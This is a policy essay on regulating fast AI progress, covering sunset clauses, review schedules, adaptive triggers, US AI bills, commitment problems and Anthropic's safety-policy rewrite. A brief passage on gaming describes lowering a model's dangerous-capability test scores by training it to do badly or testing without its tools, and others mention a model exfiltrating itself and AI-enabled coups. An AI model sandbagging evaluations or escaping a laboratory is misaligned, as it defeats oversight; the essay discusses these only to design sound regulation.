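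Winter and Bullock argue that people who want sweeping restrictions on AI should still support their measures, because such restrictions have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The measures would also be useful under stricter rules, since enforcing any limit requires inspectors. But someone who wants limits may worry that politicians will pass a reporting law and then treat the problem as solved, a concern Winter and Bullock don't address.

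Some advocates of slower AI development are asking for the option to slow it later. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The think tank recommends that Washington and Beijing prepare guidelines and verification measures together to create what it calls "option value" for later cooperation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for institutions to evaluate frontier AI, and says democratic processes should decide the pace of progress. Building such capacity is popular partly because it places very little burden on the companies until someone uses it.

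The example can also support people who want no new powers. If the chance of danger is 1%, building without any means of stopping is worth 9.5, and adding one lowers that to 8.9 at best. Bullock tries to persuade these people on different grounds, arguing that if rapid progress causes a surge of public demand for regulation, companies may prefer a government that can respond with narrow, competent rules. Others would leave most regulation to government-licensed private regulators. Winter and Bullock like the idea but point out that the leading proposals all need a capable public office to supervise those regulators.

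### When to use the option

Another reader of Bullock's article thought that building capacity would be easier than deciding when to use it. Winter and Bullock say that governments should act if it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, and they mention rules that take effect when a preset condition is met. They don't propose the conditions, and it seems that no one who recommends keeping options open has got governments to agree on any.

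The worked example suggests that waiting for clarity would be a mistake. It assumed that warnings, when they come, are unmistakable. Suppose instead that the evidence is mixed, and the government has reached the last day on which it could still stop. If *p* is now its estimate of the chance of danger, carrying on is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 10 − 50*p*,

which is negative whenever *p* is above 20%. The government started with an estimate of 30%. It therefore has to stop unless it has found evidence that the AI is safer than it first thought, and an absence of bad news may not be enough. With a starting estimate of 5%, the default would be to carry on. Any law that creates a power to stop should specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear on that last day.

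## Do expiry dates and scheduled reviews keep laws sensible?

The simplest way to settle in advance what happens when nobody acts is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the United States, passing or repealing a law normally takes the House, the Senate and the president. As Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation*, Elbridge Gerry told the First Congress that without an end date on a new import tax, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. With an end date, any one of them can block its renewal instead. For example, if the House turns against a law that requires AI developers to report their largest training runs, a sunset clause lets it end the law by refusing to renew it, without needing the Senate or the president to agree.

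Supporters of a temporary law have to assemble a majority twice, once to pass it and again to renew it. Gersen expects the first majority to be easier to find than it would be for a permanent law. He also expects the law to need less defending at first, because opponents have little reason to fight for repeal if they can wait for it to expire. Renewing it then takes more effort than defending a permanent law would. He finds no general answer to which kind of law takes more effort in total, but much of the effort shifts to the renewal date and to whoever is in office by then.

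Interest groups bargain at that date too. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), and one that lasts *T* years is worth

*v*(1 − δ<sup>*T*</sup>)/(1 − δ).

With an annual discount factor of δ = 0.9, a five-year law is worth about 41% as much to the industry as a permanent one. The industry should offer less for it, but legislators can ask for the industry's support again five years later. The difference in value is smaller if the early years matter most. A developer that expects takeoff within five years may value a five-year exemption from regulation almost as highly as a permanent one.

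People often confuse sunset clauses with two other devices that use dates.

| Device | What it does | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it | The law lapses |
| Review duty | Requires officials to report on a law by a set date | The law continues unchanged |
| Fixed-term ban | Forbids something for a set number of years | The ban runs its full term, then ends |

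A fixed-term ban is legally a kind of temporary law. But legislators use it to prevent an activity for a while, whereas they usually add a sunset clause so that the legislature will review the law.

The main argument for revisiting laws is that legislators will know more later. Alexander Hamilton used it to defend the constitutional rule that Congress can fund an army for at most two years at a time. He thought the repeated vote would make legislators deliberate and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, where first judgements are often wrong and fear can distort them, but he warns that legislators may examine a renewal less closely than the original law. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás makes a similar case for sunset clauses in the regulation of new technologies. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses give lawmakers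 better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that her argument is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too broadly.

### What happened when the dates arrived

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and by 1982 36 states had such laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. The laws set end dates for state agencies, many of them licensing boards, and required a review before each date. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, surveyed the results for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted these laws from the start. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. They ended almost one in five, modified one in three, and renewed fewer than half with little or no change.

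The effect seems to have faded quickly. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* cites totals of 271 bodies ended by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. The totals come from different surveys, but if they are comparable, the states went from ending about 45 bodies a year to about eight. Florida ended 90 agencies and created 104 new ones. Twelve of the 36 states repealed or suspended their sunset laws, and most of those twelve had legislatures with little capacity for detailed reviews. A typical review took 500 staff hours.

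The people under review also provided the most input. Stephens found that in 70% of the states, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the officials who replied heard only from the licensed professions. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' advice. A review of an AI law would probably have the same problem, since a few developers would know more about the subject than anyone else and have more at stake.

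Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study with a much more favourable result. The study associates adopting a sunset law with an average rise of about 27% in a state's real GDP per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that laws that mainly closed a few hundred boards and agencies caused so large a rise. The estimate also shrinks when the researchers leave out states without a good match for comparison, which suggests that a subset of states accounts for the largest figures. The study's more plausible finding is that the gains tapered off after about five years, perhaps because early reviews cleared a backlog of useless agencies and the rest learned how to survive later reviews.

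Evidence on temporary laws in general is scarce. The best comes from Israel. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary laws it examined had expired, although scholars commonly assume that such laws rarely end. But many temporary laws deal with passing problems that nobody wants to legislate on again, so this finding is weaker evidence about laws that create lasting powers. Kotler Hadari (2020) reports in *The political turmoil* that Israel's parliament has extended the state of emergency declared in 1948 every year since. Ministers also kept extending a rule that let security guards take their guns home for five years in total, while critics complained that nobody was collecting data on its effects.

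American surveillance law shows how a deadline affects bargaining. After a three-month extension in late 2005, Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, its main response to the attacks of September 2001. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, dates from 2008. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, enough House Republicans defected to defeat a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, and Congress instead passed two short extensions, the second for 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). In June, the House failed to pass another extension as members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The authority was then a day or two from its first lapse.

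The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the Section 702 programme. Yet CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) reports that one obstacle to renewal was a dispute over the president's choice of intelligence chief. A lapse would not have stopped the collection immediately, because a court authorises it for a year at a time and the law lets it continue until that authorisation ends (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

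By contrast, Congress let the federal ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapse in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. These cases suggest that expiry dates do not reliably remove bad laws and keep good ones. They give an advantage to those content to let a law lapse, and in the case of Section 702 the expiry date also gave leverage to people with an unrelated grievance.

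Legislators might still accept that disadvantage if an expiry date helped them pass the law. Some members of Israel's parliament have said they would support a law as a temporary measure but oppose it as a permanent one. But *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022), which reports an experiment with 1,639 American adults, found that adding an expiry date did not raise overall support for proposed health laws. It made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Legislators may respond differently from these members of the public because they bargain for a living.

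### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025, Congress came close to passing a fixed-term ban on state AI regulation. A budget bill included a moratorium that, in its main form, would have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI, broadly defined, for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Winter and Bullock's main objection is that the moratorium would have removed nearly all state AI laws before Congress had settled on federal rules to replace them. When Congress has overridden state laws on new technologies, it first decided on a federal approach and then removed the state laws that conflicted with it. Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have lifted the moratorium early or written the missing rules. Winter and Bullock would rather wait to see which state laws are a real burden and override those, preferably in the same bill that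 creates a federal standard.

The ten-year limit made the moratorium look more cautious than it was. If the moratorium had taken effect in July 2025, any 18-month takeoff that began between then and the end of 2033 would have finished before it expired. The expiry date would have been useful only if takeoff was slow or AGI took a long time to arrive.

After the vote, California and New York enacted laws that require frontier developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. In December 2025, President Trump tried another approach, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't overturn any state law, so the courts or Congress would have to do that.

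Several AI laws already include expiry or review dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 was due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027. California's law requires officials to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update its definitions. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider annually whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It also requires a review of the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Where officials have no power to amend part of a law, a review can only recommend changes to it. Winter and Bullock give an example from the EU Act, which regulates AI models instead of the companies that make them. This has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

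### A takeoff between two reviews

Suppose a legislature reviews its AI law every five years, and an 18-month takeoff begins at a random moment. The takeoff misses both the last review and the next one if it starts in the first three and a half years of the five. More generally, if takeoff lasts *L* years and reviews are *T* years apart, with *T* longer than *L*, the chance that no review happens during takeoff is

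(*T* − *L*)/*T*.

For the five-year cycle this is 3.5/5, or 70%. With annual reviews it is zero, since an 18-month takeoff always includes at least one.

A review during takeoff may still come too late to be useful. If legislators need a year to turn its findings into law, the review has to happen in the first six months.

| Time between reviews | Chance that an 18-month takeoff contains no review | Chance that a review leaves at least a year to act |
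|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 70% | 10% |
| 10 years | 85% | 5% |

A year is optimistic, since the AI Act took more than three. The states in Stephens's survey began planning each review an average of 18 months before the agency's end date, as long as the whole takeoff in this example. Annual reviews would therefore help much more if officials could change some rules without a new law.

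The assumption of a random start is also too optimistic if AGI comes soon. An 18-month takeoff that begins at any time in 2027 will end before the first full review of the AI Act is due. In a ten-year takeoff, even a five-year cycle guarantees two reviews, and more frequent ones might mostly waste staff time. Half the states in Stephens's survey complained that sunset reviews took too long.

### Who controls the renewal vote

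Expiry dates should work best in the slow and dispersed scenario, where ordinary legislatures would hold the renewal votes, with years of evidence and many companies lobbying in different directions. Even if a useful law lapsed by accident, legislators would have time to pass it again. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can change behaviour in ways that don't depend on enforcement, so some of the law's effects might also last. For example, a company that had built a testing team to comply might keep it.

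If progress is slow but power is concentrated, the government may depend on the firms whose obligations are up for renewal. Those firms would need to win over both chambers and the president to repeal a permanent safety law, but only one chamber, or perhaps only the leaders who schedule its votes, to block the renewal of an expiring one. Expiry works against the firms when the law favours them, as with an exemption from liability or a ban on state regulation, because they then have to find a majority to renew it.

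In the fast and dispersed scenario, legislators would have to divide their time between renewals and emergencies. National executives would probably be relying on temporary powers, and short extensions might become routine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Israel's parliament first let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days, and by November 2020 it had extended the power to January 2021. Expiry dates on such powers would still be useful, because the government would have to defend the powers in public each time it sought an extension.

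A renewal vote protects people least in the fast and concentrated scenario, because it works only if legislators can safely refuse and the government will obey them. A leader who commands the most capable AI might win the vote through intimidation or ignore the result. A refusal would be more effective if it also cut off something the leader needed, such as the army's money under Hamilton's rule, but even that leverage might not last long.

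Frequent expiry dates also have a serious drawback in both fast scenarios. A safeguard with an annual expiry date is certain to come up for renewal during an 18-month takeoff, just as an annual review is certain to fall within it. If a reporting rule or whistleblower law lapses then, the government loses its source of information about the laboratories when it most needs it. A five-year expiry date has only a 30% chance of falling during the takeoff. Safeguards should therefore have frequent reviews but no expiry date, or a distant one. Emergency powers and special privileges for developers are better candidates for early expiry, because their supporters should have to keep making the case for them.

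Some harms last longer than the law that permitted them. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that if a temporary law punished theft by amputation, its expiry would be no comfort to a man who had already lost his hand. Similarly, a two-year permission to publish the weights of powerful models would have permanent effects, even if it expired on schedule.

The hardest case is an emergency power to halt training, because the government could abuse it but might also need it badly on the day it expires. Drafters can reduce the risk of an accidental lapse by requiring a vote well before the deadline or allowing a short grace period. Colorado, for example, lets an agency continue for a year after its end date while it winds up its affairs. Bar-Siman-Tov recommends letting only the legislature extend a temporary law, and only after it receives a report on the law's effects. These measures would make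 the decision better informed, but the deadline would still fall on the same date whether AI progress had stalled or a takeoff was under way.

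## Can rules be written to change as AI changes?

Legislators can write rules that change in response to events as well as on set dates. Lawyers and planners call this adaptive regulation. It needs a rule, indicators that someone monitors, a trigger, a prepared response, and an official with the authority to carry it out. For example, a law might require AI developers to report what share of their research AI systems do without human help. If the share at any company passed half, a named minister would send inspectors into its laboratories within a month. The arrangement fails if any part is missing, since a minister without trained inspectors, for instance, could do little in response.

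### Thirty years of air quality reviews

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that practise "planned adaptation", meaning that the government commits in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Of the 32 reported initiatives they collected, only five met the definition. Six of the others promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any of these reviews took place. The highway safety regulator studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the studies had led it to adjust one.

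The most developed of the five programmes covers air quality. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after that check.

EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after someone sued. But by 2010 it had completed reviews for six pollutants and changed many of the limits, relaxing some and tightening others. The rules on airborne particles changed the most. EPA first measured all suspended particles together. After studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had paid for extra research timed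 to inform the coming reviews. Nobody can know whether EPA would have made the same changes without a schedule, but the reviews gave scientists a reason to study a question that officials would otherwise have treated as closed.

McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted planned adaptation. Officials worried that companies would resist a rule that might soon be relaxed, and that changing their minds would look weak. The researchers also suspect that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps disrupting their plans. Where planned adaptation exists, Congress or another outsider has usually imposed it. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule.

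The particle standard changed three times in about thirty years, which is far too slow for AI, even in a ten-year takeoff. Aviation is a better model. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident, so reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after a dispute over cargo doors that had failed in flight on DC-10 airliners. Regulators and others have since carried out more than 80% of its 10,000-plus recommendations.

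### Sell-by dates for policies

Water planners try to work out in advance when each of their measures will stop being good enough. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods for doing this. Planners choose signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the signpost values at which they take a step they have already prepared. They also estimate each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets its goal. Those conditions arrive at different times in different scenarios, so a measure's "sell-by date" varies too.

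The planners then draw something like a metro map. Each line represents a measure and ends where that measure stops working, and transfer stations show where planners could switch to another. In one invented example, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Of the four possible replacements, two would last the full century, one would last only about five years, and one would do well unless a particular scenario came true. The dates only need to be roughly right for the map to show that choosing the five-year measure means having to choose again almost immediately.

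Haasnoot and colleagues apply the method to water management in the Rhine delta, but only as an illustration, because the results of such a plan take decades to appear.

A map of AI policies might start with a reporting law. The law stops working when officials no longer have time to act on a report, which could be many years away in a slow takeoff and a few months away in a fast one. Next might come inspectors who work inside the laboratories, then limits on how fast a company may increase its models' capabilities, and then a power to halt training. The government has to prepare each policy while the previous one still works.

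### Who may change a definition

An AI law's definition of which systems it covers is often the part that becomes outdated fastest. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock think this cutoff was sensible at the time but more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models then available. The final training run of its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed a new bill to correct the cutoff. Compute thresholds fixed in statute go out of date in a similar way.

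Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency write the definition and update it regularly. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 came closer to this, because they had no cost cutoff and their definition was easier to update. The legislature probably added the cutoff to assure start-ups that the law would never apply to them, and an agency free to change the number could not have given them that assurance. A legislature could compromise by letting an agency move the threshold but exempting companies below a certain size. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, varied its requirements with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

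Letting an agency write definitions also raises a question of legitimacy, because voters can't remove the agency's officials. Winter and Bullock accept this drawback because AI is so important to national security, but they would limit what the agency may decide.

The EU's AI Act mixes the two approaches. The European Commission can change some parts by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. These parts include various procedures and the annexes. One annex lists high-risk uses of AI, so the Commission can add a new use to that list fairly quickly. The EU's AI Office also has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk". The core definitions are fixed, and so is the list of banned uses, which is in the main text of the law and takes ordinary legislation to extend.

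### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who gathers the evidence and how much the regulator may decide.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
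|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block or halt models, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

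A licence that applies only at release is a weak safeguard in a fast takeoff, because it doesn't cover a company's internal use of its models. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could also make companies set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The provision delegates a great deal of power in a few words, and it contains no number that a company could plan around or a court could easily apply.

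The SAFE AI Act also has the clearest problem with timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. An 18-month takeoff that started on the day of signing would be over by then. Until then, the Secretary could order a halt but would not have the evaluators whose findings would show when one was needed. The other two bills have less clear timetables, but both depend on a regulator that doesn't exist yet and on outside organisations with enough staff to test every advanced model.

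The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking experts for comments on it. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill's power to halt models is meant for those that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Because an official judges whether a model meets that standard, developers can't evade it by staying just under a numerical threshold, but they can dispute the official's decision in court while the model keeps running.

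### Which evidence should trigger which policy

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing policy on different evidence in different fields. Security policy should respond to what models have been shown to do. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it, so officials need to test models before release. Officials also need to ask whether the new ability makes an attack easier, since other obstacles may remain.

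Economic policy can wait for measurable effects, such as job losses, lower wages or jumps in productivity. Support for research and training should continue regardless of beliefs about timelines, because laboratories and skilled people take years to develop and stop-start funding wastes much of the money.

This scheme suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI suddenly took over a large share of office work, retraining would not help much, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. They also point out that a government can't improvise unemployment insurance or portable benefits after layoffs begin, so the payment system has to be in place before the evidence triggers its use.

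Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating any of these indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams, topped benchmarks that were expected to stay hard for years, and gained users extremely quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would use indicators to prompt reassessment and give officials a shared vocabulary, without committing anyone to a particular response.

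No government had promised to do anything when an AI passed a bar exam, so the lack of a response shows what happens without a commitment and is weaker evidence against triggers than it looks. If-then commitments are rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, and their supporters want to debate the response beforehand. Such rules are also easier to agree on. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help novices make biological weapons gives up little by accepting strict controls on any model that can.

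Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives another reason to publish triggers. In experiments based on climate change, groups of players have to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Even players who understand the stakes and want to cooperate contribute far less when they are unsure where the dangerous threshold lies, because each expects the others to hold back. The dangerous thresholds for AI are also unknown, but with a published trigger, each company and government at least knows when the others intend to act.

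### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

Someone still has to decide whether a written trigger applies. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI development. The threshold is met if the company either observes that acceleration or expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR had published its assessment of the company's acceleration five days earlier.

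If the policy had required observation, the threshold would still have been unmet by the company's own account. An expectation trigger gives earlier warning, which is valuable in a fast takeoff, but it leaves the date largely to the company's judgement. With the same data, a more cautious company might have declared the threshold met in the summer, and a more reluctant one might have waited until 2027. Outsiders could hardly have proved either wrong, since much of the evidence is confidential. A law with an expectation trigger should therefore let an independent evaluator declare the condition met without the developer's agreement.

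### A registry of prepared responses

The leading developers' safety policies already contain triggers and promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, though companies can rewrite these promises. Mengesha objects that each policy covers only what one company will do about one kind of hazard. No policy covers a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biology laboratories. Companies, cloud providers and governments might first discuss such a case with each other during a real crisis.

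He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant crisis, specifying what would make them act, what they would do, and what staff and money they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and might discover, for example, that two agencies were counting on the same cloud provider to shut down a model, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. Sensitive plans would stay confidential.

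A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would forfeit if their declared trigger occurred and they failed to act. But a bond gives a company a reason to declare a trigger that will almost never occur. The authority would have to score plans with vague or extreme triggers lower, and companies would lobby over the scores.

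Mengesha concedes that companies may file plans they have no intention of following, and that a full set of plans could make everyone feel safer than they are. Regular drills would expose some of this. Rival powers are unlikely to share their plans, so he suggests starting within one country, or between close partners such as the United States and Britain. A basic registry would need only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular drills. It would be most useful in the dispersed scenarios, where many organisations have to act together, and wouldn't help much if one developer held most of the power and didn't want to be stopped.

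### How fast progress defeats a trigger

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose officials track the length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own, and this length doubles every *D* months. If AI becomes dangerous at length *X* and the response takes *m* months, the trigger can be no higher than

*X* × 2<sup>−*m*/*D*</sup>.

The table shows the highest safe trigger as a percentage of the dangerous level.

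| Time needed to respond | Length doubles every 6 months | Length doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 1 month | 89% | 79% |

A government that needs 18 months to respond has to act on very early signs, when few people would believe there was a danger. It will also have too little time if progress speeds up. Suppose it sets the trigger at 12.5% because the length has been doubling every six months. If the doubling time then falls to three months, the government will have only nine months to respond. Officials should therefore watch the rate of progress as well as its level, and lower their triggers when the rate rises.

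If a response takes only a month, the government can wait for much stronger evidence before acting, and a sudden acceleration does less damage. Preparing the response therefore matters more than choosing exactly the right trigger number, which nobody knows how to do.

Indicators also have to arrive quickly. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking many indicators in real time, as financial traders do, and looking for sudden jumps as well as trends. Much of this data exists only inside the leading laboratories. No company wants to share it first, because competitors might benefit and regulators might react, so an industry agreement or a law would have to make all of them report in the same format.

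### Gaming and false alarms

Leading benchmarks often become useless within two years because models reach the top scores or the test questions leak into their training data. Both problems usually make AI look more capable than it is. A legal trigger gives developers a reason to make it look less capable, for example if a high score on a test of hacking ability brings inspectors or delays a release. A developer can lower the score by training the model to do badly on such questions or by testing it without its best tools. Secret questions and tests that change every month, which Sarma and colleagues recommend to prevent leaks, would make this harder. Evaluators would also need enough access to the model to try to bring out abilities the developer did not want to find.

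Even tests run honestly raise false alarms, especially when real dangers are rare. If 20 of 1,000 new models have some dangerous ability, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so only 27% of the alarms are real.

A government might still be right to act on every alarm. In the earlier example of a government on the last day it could stop, halting was the better choice whenever the chance of danger was above 20%. But nearly three out of four halts would prove unnecessary, and Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. After several false alarms, legislators might abolish the trigger before it was needed.

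Requiring a second, independent test with the same accuracy to confirm each alarm would raise the share of real alarms to 87%, but the combined tests would miss about four of the 20 dangerous models instead of two. The two tests may make the same errors, in which case the second would add less than calculated here.

Staged responses would make false alarms less disruptive without missing as many dangerous models. A single flag could automatically trigger a minor, reversible step, such as two weeks of further testing by government staff before anyone uses the model. Halting a training run would require a second flag or an official's decision. The law could let a minister cancel the automatic step, but only with published reasons. This safeguard would be weakest in the slow and concentrated scenario, where the minister's department might rely on the flagged company's models.

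## What makes a commitment hold after power has shifted?

A minister can sincerely promise to halt any AI model that fails a safety test, then have good reason to back down once hospitals depend on that model. Economists call it time inconsistency when the best policy to announce today may not be the best one to follow later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they expect that, once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood.

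Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules that are hard to change. They suggested that new economic policy rules might take effect only after a two-year delay, so that nobody could change them for a quick gain. For AI, the drawback is that a two-year delay would outlast an 18-month takeoff.

### A promise to share the gains

Suppose a state offers an AI firm land and electricity if the firm promises it 30% of its profits, and that the firm would make a profit of 100 with the state's help and 40 without it. If the firm keeps its promise, it is left with 70, which is still more than 40. But once the data centres are running, the firm can keep all 100 by refusing to pay. A state that expects this won't help, and the firm will make only 40. The firm is therefore better off if someone can force it to pay.

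Let *G* be the firm's profit, *q* the chance that a court makes it pay, and *F* what it then also loses in fines and customers. Paying costs 0.3*G*, while refusing costs *q*(0.3*G* + *F*) on average. The firm does better to pay when

*q* ≥ 0.3*G*/(0.3*G* + *F*).

If the fine *F* is 50 and the profit is 100, the court has to succeed at least 37.5% of the time. If AGI raises the profit to 1,000, the court has to succeed about 86% of the time, because the fine is much smaller than the debt. A firm that rich could also threaten to leave the country or switch off services the state needs, which lowers *q*, the court's chance of success. A windfall clause, in which a firm pledges part of any extraordinary profits, has the same problem.

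### What can hold a promise in place

| What holds the promise | What a promise-breaker risks | How AGI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Orders to pay, and seizure of assets | Events outrun trials, or the state depends on the defendant |
| Reputation | Future partners and customers | The winner no longer needs partners |
| Deposits held by others | The deposit | A fixed sum becomes trivial beside the gains |
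| Mutual dependence | Something only the other side supplies | AI replaces workers, then perhaps suppliers |
| Control split among several parties | A veto by the others | One party comes to dominate the rest, or no longer needs their consent |

Deposits hold up better if their value rises with the gains. In the example, a trustee who held 30% of the firm's shares from the start would not have to wait for the firm to hand over money. But the value of those shares would still depend on the courts' power to protect them.

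Mutual dependence will probably fade unevenly. Office workers may lose their bargaining power quickly, but chip factories take years to build, so a country that makes chipmaking machines could keep its leverage for longer. Split control has usually rested on rulers' need for soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that need.

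### How AI companies' promises have fared

AI companies' safety policies have depended mostly on reputation, because each company writes its own policy and can rewrite it. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

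According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause and turned protection against theft of model weights by the most capable states into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals.

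Part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy was that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he saw no way to meet the next level of security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, and thought pausing would be a mistake for Anthropic. He felt that this prospect was also putting pressure on the company's risk assessments. In his view, whether a rigid commitment hinders bad decisions or good ones depends on how well its drafters predicted the future.

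Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that competitors would weaken their own policies. On balance, though, they preferred candour to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

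The rewrite looks like time inconsistency, since Anthropic gave up the promise as it was becoming harder to keep. It also looks like learning, since the thresholds were ambiguous. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, because the company that judged the promise mistaken was the one that would have had to pause. They would have had more reason to trust the change if an independent body had needed to approve it.

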